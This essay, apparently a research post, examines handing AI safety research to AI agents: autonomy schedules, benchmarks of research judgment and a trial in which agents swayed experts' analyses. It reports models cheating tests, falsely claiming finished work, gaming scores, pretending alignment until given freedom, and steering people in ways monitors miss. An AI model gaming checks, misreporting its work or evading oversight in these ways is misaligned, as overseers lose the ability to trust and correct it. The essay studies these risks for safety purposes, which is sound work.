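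The first of Clymer's two conditions is that the agents are more capable than the people at everything the task requires. A company could assess the agents much as it does job applicants, by having experts question them and by watching them do real work for several months. To see how they handle long projects, it could remove AI safety research published in 2024 from a model's training data and check whether the model can reach the same results. Clymer expects such tests to be so expensive that a company would run only a few.

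The second condition is that the agents are about as safe as they appear to be, which Clymer thinks is harder to establish. A company could combine four arguments for it:

- The agents behaved safely in tests that resemble the work they will take over, and they were not pretending.
- The agents watch each other closely enough that none of them could do serious harm unnoticed.
- Agents under human supervision have already studied whether to hand over, so thoroughly that more study would probably not change the answer.
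- The agents have incentives to behave well, such as rewards for reporting each other.

Although the essay is about a complete handover, Clymer expects human involvement to shrink gradually, with no single moment when people leave the process. A company could therefore hand over control without deciding to. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, they do the equivalent of 5,000 eight-hour workdays, and a researcher who still presses "approve" can't follow that much work. With a schedule, the company at least has to decide what it is handing over and when.

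### A schedule for one research agent

Suppose a company wants to give an agent more freedom on projects like the web-page filter. The agent would first choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before a training run, such as how strongly each batch of text changes the model's weights. Later it would choose the experiments, including the size of the small models and the benchmarks. In the last stage it would choose the research questions. People would still approve large training runs at every stage.

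Checking a decision costs the company some of a researcher's time, and leaving it unchecked means paying for any error. If the researcher would catch every error, the agent should decide alone once

(chance of an error) < (cost of one check) / (cost of one error).

The company also needs enough evidence that the agent's error rate is that low. An agent that errs once in 100 decisions has a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making 300 decisions without an error, so after 300 error-free decisions the company can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100. In general, the number of error-free decisions it needs is about three divided by the highest acceptable error rate. The table applies this to the three stages, with invented figures for the hours of researcher time involved.

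| The agent chooses | Cost of a check | Cost of an error | Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free decisions needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | 1 hour | 100 hours | 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 weeks, at 100 a week |
| Experiments | 1 hour | 500 hours | 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 75 weeks, at 20 a week |
| Research questions | 10 hours | 10,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 years, at 30 a year |

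The first stage is easy because the company can train small models with the agent's settings and with a researcher's, and a computer can compare the results. A poor setting wastes one small run. After a month of good results, the company could let the agent choose the settings and have a researcher check a few random cases each week.

Experiments are harder because someone has to judge whether each one answers its intended question. The company could shorten the 75 weeks by using finished projects whose outcome it knows and the agent doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test of this kind, in which an agent gets the notes and logs from part of a completed project and has to continue it. For the filter, the company would check whether the agent noticed that some forum threads contained benchmark questions, and whether it reported the half-point loss on general knowledge.

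No company can wait 100 years for the third record, and it may take months to find out whether even one research question was a good choice. Before letting the agent choose questions alone, a company would need another kind of evidence, such as Clymer's test with a year of research removed. If that evidence wasn't convincing, people would keep choosing the questions.

Under the formula, if the researcher catches only half of the agent's errors, each check is worth half as much, so the acceptable error rate doubles and the agent needs only half as long a record. A company could therefore make its agents look ready sooner by letting its reviewers get worse. To prevent this, it could set the required error rates at the start, assuming good reviewers, and try to improve the reviewers if they fall short.

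A record also applies to only one model, and a company may replace its model several times in 75 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues report that the leading companies expect agents to develop their own successors without people between 2027 and 2028. A 75-week trial that began in December 2026 would end in May 2028. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* warns more generally that faster progress could outpace the ability to assess risks. A company could save time by giving each new model the decisions its predecessor had faced and having people examine only the cases where the two disagreed, but this would miss any mistake that both models made.

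The stages also overlap. Bowkis and colleagues point out that tasks which look mechanical contain many small judgments. An agent that searches another model for bad behaviour, for instance, decides which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the model does. An agent that is free to choose experiments will therefore have some influence over the direction of research before it has shown that it can be trusted to set that direction. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human researchers in the last stage to a funding body that evaluates the results of a grant.

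### From work people can check to work they can't

The agent builds its record on decisions people can check, but the company would most like to rely on that record where checking is difficult. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives reasons to doubt that good performance on the first kind of decision carries over to the second. Current models cheat and exaggerate, and Bowkis and colleagues report that this seems to get worse on harder tasks. When coding tasks were impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Newer models may do better, but a long record on tasks these models could complete would have done little to predict either rate.

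Anthropic's project in which agents reduced ten measurable alignment failures has a similar limitation. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research. They could still look like a strong reason to give agents more freedom, because the agents beat the ideas of 28 people who each had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and a paper on the failure in question. But the researchers checked for damage to a model's other abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, and they didn't test whether the improvements would survive a long period of further reinforcement learning. Someone had to notice these gaps, and noticing them is part of the judgment an agent would need before it could choose research questions.

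Mistakes could also spread further once agents choose what to measure, because every later project that uses a slightly wrong measure will have the same fault.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to get reliable work on tasks that people can't judge well. One is to train an agent on a related task that people can judge. For example, a company that wants an agent to design good tests of honesty could train it to predict the results of existing tests. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict a bad measure. The company would need to understand how training carries over to new tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues cite Carlsmith for this approach. If Pachocki is right that no satisfactory theory of this exists yet, that is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the approach soon.

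The other way is to split a hard judgment into easier ones. In a debate, two AI systems argue about whether a piece of research is sound until they reach one disputed point that a person can settle. This could help with a single experiment, but it is less suited to deciding whether a model is safe, because that decision draws on many uncertain results that may all be wrong for the same reason. Some of the smaller questions will also need judgment, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about an ordinary one.

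A more practical reply is to test how an agent behaves when its supervisor can't follow the work but an expert can. For example, people without expertise in statistics would supervise the agent on a statistics problem, and expert statisticians would then score the result. Bowkis and colleagues propose tasks like these for testing oversight methods. If the agent did sound work for supervisors it could easily have fooled, that would be better evidence than another thousand correct hyperparameters. It would justify giving the agent somewhat more freedom, though the test couldn't cover research that no expert can judge.

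Employers also promote people on the basis of easier work than the new job involves. A research lead, for example, may be promoted to set a company's priorities without having done so before. But employers have seen many careers and know roughly how success in one job relates to success in the next. Clymer accepts that the standard of evidence should be higher for AI than for people because much less is known about AI.

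### Agents that behave well until they are free

The calculation behind the schedule holds only if an agent keeps behaving as it did during the trial. If the agent behaved well only to gain more freedom, its record would be as perfect after 3,000 decisions as after 300. Anthropic's deliberately misaligned model, Hacker-Opus, showed that standard alignment tests can miss such a model.

Much of the agent's track record would come from ordinary work, where its choices have real effects. This should expose an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test. But an agent with a longer-term plan could still choose every hyperparameter and run every experiment properly, and wait to misbehave until it controlled the research questions.

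Clymer's argument from testing explicitly depends on ruling out this kind of pretence. If the agents aren't pretending, it would be odd for their behaviour to change suddenly when they start similar work with less supervision. In a reply on the essay's page, someone considers an agent that plans to do its six-month tasks safely and turn against its developers once it has to create a successor, and suggests that such a thought might be detectable. That seems possible, but in OpenAI's experience models' written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what they are doing, so a company would probably have to look for such thoughts in a model's internal activity.

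A company could also prepare for the possibility that its agents are pretending. Clymer describes four models that monitor and test one another. If one stops doing its job, the others should quickly find out, so harm gets through only if all four fail within a short time. Clymer compares this to a dictator who is hated by almost everyone but stays in power because opponents can't coordinate. The comparison is less reassuring if the four models are copies, since each could predict fairly well what the others would do. Clymer agrees that such controls are fragile and would use them as a second layer of defence behind alignment.

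METR's October 2026 review examined part of a risk report in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it based that conclusion mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

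This is a problem for earned autonomy, which gives agents more freedom as they become more capable. The improvement that qualifies an agent for the next stage would also weaken METR's main reason for thinking it safe. Better research results wouldn't show that the agent is trustworthy, so a company would need separate evidence of that for the later stages.

### Who decides that an agent is ready

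The company that runs the trial also benefits if the agent passes, because it can do more research with fewer people. It chooses the tasks, decides what counts as an error and controls what outsiders learn. Examples left out of the public version of METR's review led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draws attention to the money involved. Anthropic commissioned METR's separate assessment of how much AI speeds up its research, the one with the redacted evidence. METR published it two weeks before Anthropic's planned share offering, in which the company sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. These facts show how much could depend on a judgment about what a company's agents can do, though they don't show that money influenced the findings or the redactions, for which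 Anthropic gave a different reason.

Agents may also end up writing the evidence about whether to trust agents. In the later stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents increasingly assemble the overall safety assessment of the next model, in forms less and less familiar to people. One of Clymer's strategies is to ask an AI adviser whether the company should trust that adviser. People would keep a full log of the work behind the answer, read parts of the log and ask the adviser whether it had considered particular objections. Reading parts of the log works only if each claim rests on clearly stated assumptions that someone can check separately.

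Outside supervision could reduce the company's influence. Companies now report on the handover voluntarily and sporadically, and Pistillo and colleagues want them to report directly to government under a common standard. Officials could then see that an agent had moved from choosing experiments to choosing questions, but that knowledge alone would not let them stop the change.

For the stages where mistakes would be most serious, an outside body could choose the test projects and decide whether the agent passes. Its members would need access to confidential research, as METR's staff had, and someone other than the company would have to pay them. They could also make each approval expire when a new model arrives, so the company would have to present new evidence before that model took over the same decisions.

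## Whether AI judges research as well as people do

An outside body deciding whether an agent is ready to choose experiments or research questions would want to compare its choices with those of good researchers. In tests from 2026, AI matched or beat experts at improving a score that somebody else had defined. It did worse at telling a promising research proposal from a weak one, although experts also agree with each other on this less than one might expect.

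### Choosing the next step

Anthropic picked 129 moments from early 2026 sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. Anthropic gave several Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, with access to how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

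Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better, winning more than half of them doesn't make the model the better judge. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose every step is of one kind or the other, and a share *d* of a researcher's steps are detours. The model's overall win rate is then roughly

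0.64 × *d* + 0.20 × (1 − *d*),

which is above 50% only if *d* is above 0.68. If researchers took a detour at one step in five, the model would win about 29% of the time.

Anthropic added the strong moments to check for bias in the judge. A judge biased toward Claude's suggestions would have preferred them there too, so the 20% is reassuring. Hindsight bias is harder to rule out, because the judge had the outcome of the researcher's step but nobody had tried the model's. An untried idea looks better next to a known failure than next to a known success, which could exaggerate the difference between 64% and 20%. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of progress because both models were tested on the same moments, though it amounts to only about 17 of them.

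Researchers could still use such a model for second opinions. But Anthropic found the detours by looking back at finished sessions, and a researcher in the middle of one can't do that. The researcher would get some suggestions better than their own plan and many worse, and would have to judge which was which.

### Designing a series of experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested longer chains of choices and ran the experiments that the models proposed. The one example task they published, which they left out of the test, closely resembles the web-filter project. The participant selects 500 million tokens (pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts unseen text, with each language counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens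 of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the participant has to decide how much poor text to discard and how many times to repeat the Zulu text.

The test has eight tasks. To separate judgment from programming skill, participants only describe their experiments, and the same AI agent writes and runs the code for everyone. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for training AI. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they designed their experiments without AI help. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard for it.

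The main measure is how much computing a participant needs to reach a given score. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 40 is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison favoured the experts because it set the model's average run against the best human one. Each model run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The model refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes the result.

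Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, so being 2.3 times as efficient does not mean producing research that is 2.3 times as good. One likely reason is that progress slows late in a run. If an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining one point, a slightly better model can pass the expert's final score many hours earlier.

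The experts were still better at telling real improvements from noise. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human participants first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment from a different random starting point, the check that halved the apparent gain in the web-filter project. Skipping this check does less harm in TasteVal, where the designers deliberately chose tasks with little noise in the scoring.

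The test gives little information about original ideas. None of the models' 540 official submissions contained a component that was new to the published literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either. The test also doesn't cover the choice of problem, because its designers set all eight.

### Improving a score that people have set

Agents had more freedom in Anthropic's project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe how it worked. A small model labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the larger model to do as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

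(larger model's result − small model's result) / (larger model's result with correct labels − small model's result).

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents then recovered 97% in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison was not equal, because the agents had the researchers' code to start from and could invent new methods. Even so, the agents found several methods in directions the researchers had expected to fail.

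People chose the problem and the scoring rule, and also gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and ended with a lower score.

The agents' success did not fully carry over to other settings. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the model's score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied the method badly, and they tried only one way of getting the model's opinions.

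The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, which made the weak supervisor unnecessary. In coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They could also change one answer, resubmit and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Some trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best.

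None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, despite putting substantial effort into making the data hard to exploit. When they blocked some tricks, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. In mathematics and coding, separate test questions that were harder or came from different sources did not expose the shortcuts, because the same patterns held in those questions.

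The scores therefore couldn't show that anything was wrong. Someone had to look at how a method worked and recognise that it no longer used the weak model's supervision, which was the point of the experiment. The researchers stopped letting agents optimise on mathematics and coding, and kept those datasets for testing finished ideas. They recommend always testing on datasets the agents have never worked on. They also report that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took much less time than inventing them would have. Checking may become harder, since they expect agents that optimise only for results to produce methods that are hard to verify.

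*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the August study in which agents reduced ten alignment failures, used more checks. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor read the code before training could start, and another searched the agents' records afterwards for cheating. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved confirmed cheating, mostly retraining the same model in the hope of a lucky score. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted. But these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and they and the code monitor were both Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have shared blind spots.

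The agents worked on one failure at a time, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about half an hour and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released.

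The agents beat the ideas of 28 researchers, who had covered only seven of the ten failures. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

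More surprisingly, starting agents from a researcher's idea made no measurable difference in a comparison of 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although giving agents different directions had helped in the weak-supervision project. The August agents used a newer model and began by reading a shared survey of the literature, which may have given them enough variety.

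People still made an important contribution by choosing the benchmarks, because when agents optimised for only one, the improvement did not carry over to others. The automatic check for side effects also missed a pattern that a careful reader might catch. It rejected a method only if another ability fell by more than chance could explain. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, but each drop was small enough to pass. If rises and falls were equally likely and the cases were independent, all ten would fall only once in 1,024 times. The cases weren't fully independent, because they shared five starting models, but together the drops look much more like a real decline than any one of them does.

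### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on a judgment that can't be scored quickly. A model sees two AI safety research proposals and must say which one an experienced researcher preferred. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the model's answers are graded against expert opinion.

To create these answers, the team took 93 real proposals and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have prompted them. The model then wrote new proposals, and the team kept three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated these proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

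When researchers first rated the proposals separately, those who preferred one proposal agreed about which was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, but when a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, colleagues who had not taken part agreed 68% of the time. The team kept only pairs in which one such researcher had rated the proposals at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. Other researchers agreed with the label on the remaining 92 pairs an estimated 77% of the time.

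Low agreement limits how well even a perfect judge could score. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

With 53% agreement, a perfect judge would match the labels only 62% of the time, and with 77% agreement, 87% of the time. The filtering therefore made it possible to tell a good judge from a bad one. It also made the test easier than many real decisions, because it removed the close calls.

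The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. On the same assumptions, it would have picked the better proposal about 64% of the time, compared with 87% for a researcher. The other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so none of those 18 was clearly better than chance. The most recently released of them, Claude Opus 5, scored 51%, so there is no sign that the rapid progress on TasteVal has carried over to judging proposals.

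The calculation assumes that researchers make independent mistakes. All ten came from a fellowship programme and a research centre in the same small field, so they may share preferences unrelated to quality. One researcher also supplied about 40% of the labels. A model that correctly rated an unfashionable proposal highly would score lower on the test if the researchers had wrongly dismissed that proposal.

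Some of the models' errors do look like poor judgment. The rating instructions were to concentrate on the quality of the proposals, not on how well they answered the question. When both proposals answered the same question, models often judged them by how well they answered it instead. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs with different questions but only 31% of pairs with the same one. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Rewarding whichever proposal best answers the question is a drawback in choosing research, because the question itself may not be worth asking.

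The team also ran a small trial under real conditions. In December 2025 it had an AI write 40 proposals, picked the best two and entered them in a selection round for a research fellowship without telling the selectors that an AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Two proposals by a model that is now a year old are weak evidence, but nobody noticed that they were AI-written, so even the one that came last must have looked like ordinary research.

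### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that AI does well when an experiment soon shows whether a choice was good. Agents in the weak-supervision and alignment-failure projects could try many ideas and keep the few that worked. An agent whose ideas work only 2% of the time would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one that works in 150 attempts. A researcher whose ideas work 10% of the time has much better taste, but would have only a 57% chance in eight attempts. Wen and colleagues wonder whether such problems require taste or just a variety of ideas.

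This advantage disappears when each attempt is expensive or nobody can score it. A company can't train 150 full-size models to find out which dataset is best. It also can't use a score to decide whether that score measures the right thing.

TasteVal provides the most direct evidence for this explanation. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the practice scores from the models and left the rest of the setup nearly unchanged. Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible and might have lost just as much efficiency without them.

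The models in *TASTE* may also have had too little chance to reason. A commenter on the forum version estimated that the human raters spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models reasoned only briefly and could not search the web. Fable 5's results support the objection, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but no other model improved consistently. A better setup might raise some models' scores without closing the gap.

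The tests also use different standards for good judgment. TasteVal uses the results of experiments, while TASTE uses expert preferences. AI could be better than people at choosing research that works and worse at predicting which research people like. None of these tests can rule that out, because none compares the results of research on questions chosen by AI with the results of research on questions chosen by people.

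### A test that would settle it

A fairly easy first step would be to repeat TasteVal with the scores hidden from both the experts and the models. If the models' performance dropped much more than the experts', the models would clearly depend more on quick feedback. If both dropped by about the same amount, the explanation would have to be something else.

A company or an outside body could test whether AI chooses research questions as well as people do by collecting several hundred questions from both and arranging them in pairs. Experts and models would each predict which question in a pair would lead to more useful research. The same agents would then investigate both questions in every pair, including those that all the judges had rejected, because otherwise nobody would learn whether a rejected question was a good one. A year later, reviewers who did not know the predictions would decide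 which project was more useful, for example by checking whether its findings held in larger models and whether other teams had built on them.

An experiment would need roughly 220 projects, in 110 pairs, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 77% of the time. At TasteVal's cost of $282 per run, that would cost about $62,000. But most questions that an agent can answer so cheaply have quick feedback, and AI is already known to do well on those. Larger projects would cost far more, and companies would have replaced the models that made the predictions by the time the results were in.

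Some of the most important questions might still be unsettled after a year. For example, if a project produced a new test for hidden motives and every model passed, reviewers would have to work out whether the models had no hidden motives or the test failed to detect them.

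## Whether a person who approves AI research really decides

At the leading AI companies, people still approve the most important research decisions, but agents increasingly prepare the analysis and recommend an answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code, does the calculations and gives advice, while the expert decides what to measure, how to interpret unclear evidence and what to do next. If approvers mostly adopt the agent's view, it matters less whether they would have judged better alone.

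### The deference trial

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the randomized trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, published in October 2026. They asked 50 people who work in causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what effect something had, to analyse data with Claude Code and make a recommendation. All the participants had passed a test of causal inference, and 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years of experience, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

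The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that ran a voluntary advisory service for its members, about 40% of whom had signed up. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised farms' productivity by about 3% to 4%, and to end it otherwise. The board had not defined productivity, so the analysts had to. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions the analysts faced and the two options for each.

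| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per dollar of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare enrolled farms with the rest, adjusting for other differences between them | Compare how much each group changed over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms the estimate covers | Enrolled farms only | The full membership |
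| How to weight the farms | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count more |
| What to recommend | Expand the service | End it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option without falsifying any data, and to switch if the data clearly favoured the other option. One analyst might work with an agent that preferred yield per hectare, and the next with one that preferred yield per dollar. Because the preferences were random, any systematic difference between such analysts' choices must come from the agent and not from the merits of the options.

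On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Herdagdelen and colleagues also measure how much more often people chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative:

86% − 14% = 72 percentage points.

The 86% figure may mean that the coin settled 72% of the decisions and participants settled the other 28% themselves, matching the coin half the time by chance (72% + 14% = 86%). This assumes that nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent.

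KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side. On 39% of the decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and many participants never learned the reasons.

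People who had taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. This estimate comes from fewer decisions than the 86% figure because many participants never took a side, but it weakens the argument that people followed the agent only when they had no opinion.

### How the small choices settled the large one

The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference shifted that choice by 17 percentage points, and a shift at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the preference had no effect. This could mean the experts left the technical details to the agent and kept the important decision for themselves.

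But the technical details largely determined the recommendation. Using only the coin flips for the first four decisions, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. They did this analysis after the fact, so the result is less certain than the 86%. It is plausible, though, because 新智元 reports that each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, while the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%.

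Suppose a neutral analysis gives a gain of 3.5%, and each of the four choices raises or lowers this by one point. In five of the 16 possible combinations, the estimate is 5.5% or more, so the analyst should recommend expansion. In another five it is 1.5% or less, and the analyst should recommend ending the service. The analyst has a real decision to make only in the remaining six, where the estimate equals the threshold. In the other ten, an analyst could ignore the agent's advice about the recommendation, apply the board's rule correctly and still reach the conclusion that the coin flips had determined.

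The same could happen in the web-filter project, where the planners decide only after the benchmarks and the size of the small models are fixed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. That division doesn't necessarily leave people in charge. In the trial, the choice of a statistical method would count as a decision about how to do the work, and choices of that kind largely determined the recommendation.

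### What participants said about their decisions

After the task, participants remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick adds that people who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as the others. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected the coin flips.

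Wright concludes that the participants were presenting the agent's analysis as their own without knowing it. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they followed the agent. People asked to explain a choice normally give their reasons without saying where they heard them, just as an analyst who learned an argument from a textbook would probably not mention the textbook. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were convinced or went along without being convinced.

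Written explanations did not reveal the agent's influence, and this result matters more to a company that wants to know who is deciding. A research lead could sincerely give a sound, detailed justification for approving a project, even though an agent that favored rejection would have led them to reject it and justify that equally well.

### How far the result applies

The trial used one invented task that took about an hour, and nothing depended on the outcome. A research lead who will spend the next year dealing with the consequences of a decision has more reason to think about it. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had two years of experience or less in analysis. Wright suggests that experienced farmers might have been harder to sway.

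The people who approve AI research may be in a similar position to these analysts, though. Someone who directs several teams has to approve work in areas they know only in part, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experts are especially prone to rely too much on AI when they are slightly outside their own field. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how far participants followed the agent. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between beginners and veterans.

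Herdagdelen and colleagues instructed the agent to take a side, which a company would not normally do. But an agent without such instructions may have preferences too. In a separate check, an uninstructed agent chose the same five options in 91% of its runs. The trial doesn't establish how strongly an agent would argue for its preferences without being told to.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registering a plan beforehand prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The late registration hardly matters for the effect of 72 percentage points, which almost any reasonable analysis would have found, but it is a better reason for caution about the borderline effect on the final recommendation.

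The most important limitation is that none of the options was wrong, so the trial can't show that people would have accepted bad advice or that following the agent did any harm. The agent may have helped considerably. Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI, and IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in the method or the code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median analyst finished in 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it.

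These percentages correspond to 6 of 11 analyses and 3 of 50. Because so few people worked alone, the true share of their analyses that are flawed could be anywhere from about 28% to 79%. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since assignment wasn't random. Analysts who avoid AI may work in older ways or have less practice at this kind of coding. The difference is large enough to suggest that the agent prevented some serious errors, but it doesn't show how many.

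### One analyst and a thousand analysts

An analyst who followed the agent in this trial acted reasonably. If two methods are equally defensible and the agent already has the code for one of them, spending another hour on the choice may gain nothing. People accept suggestions from competent colleagues for the same reason.

The problem arises when many people take the same suggestion. Suppose 1,000 teams have to choose between two methods, and without advice about 500 would choose each. Anyone comparing their studies would notice if the results depended on the method. If all 1,000 teams instead consult a model that prefers the first method, and follow it as often as people did in the trial, about 860 will use that method. If that method overstates the true effect by two points and the other is accurate, the average error across all the studies rises from 1 point to about 1.7. The few accurate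 studies will also look like outliers.

Herdagdelen and colleagues warn that in such cases apparent consensus may "reflect the model's priors rather than independent judgment". No single analyst can see this happening, because each made a defensible choice.

Some evidence suggests that the harm might be limited. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) presents the abstract of a paper by Serafin Grundl, who gave AI agents and human economists the same causal inference tasks. The median estimates were generally similar. Different runs of the same model varied substantially, but the human economists produced more extreme estimates. Following AI might therefore leave the typical answer roughly unchanged and remove some human mistakes, but it could also remove the occasional unusual analysis that turns out to be right. Human and AI answers may agree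 less in AI research, where many of the methods are only a few years old, than in causal inference, where economists have spent decades developing standard methods.

Within one AI company, the advice may be more uniform than among economists. Hundreds of researchers may consult copies of the same model, and that model also helps build its successor. If its advice slightly favors tests on very small models, the company could abandon a class of ideas that only work at larger scale, even though each decision to drop one looked sensible. The trial's agent had its effect without lying. A misaligned agent could do the same by arguing honestly for whichever option suited its aims, and a monitor that looked for false statements would miss this.

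### Automation bias and its causes

Following a suggestion is a mistake when the suggestion is wrong and a reasonable check would have shown it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without enough checking, and researchers first studied it in cockpits and control rooms. In *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had students and airline pilots do simulated flight tasks with automated aids. They distinguished errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine does not report it. A research lead makes an error of commission by adopting a bad filter because an agent recommends it, and an error of omission by never asking about general knowledge because the agent's memo leaves it out.

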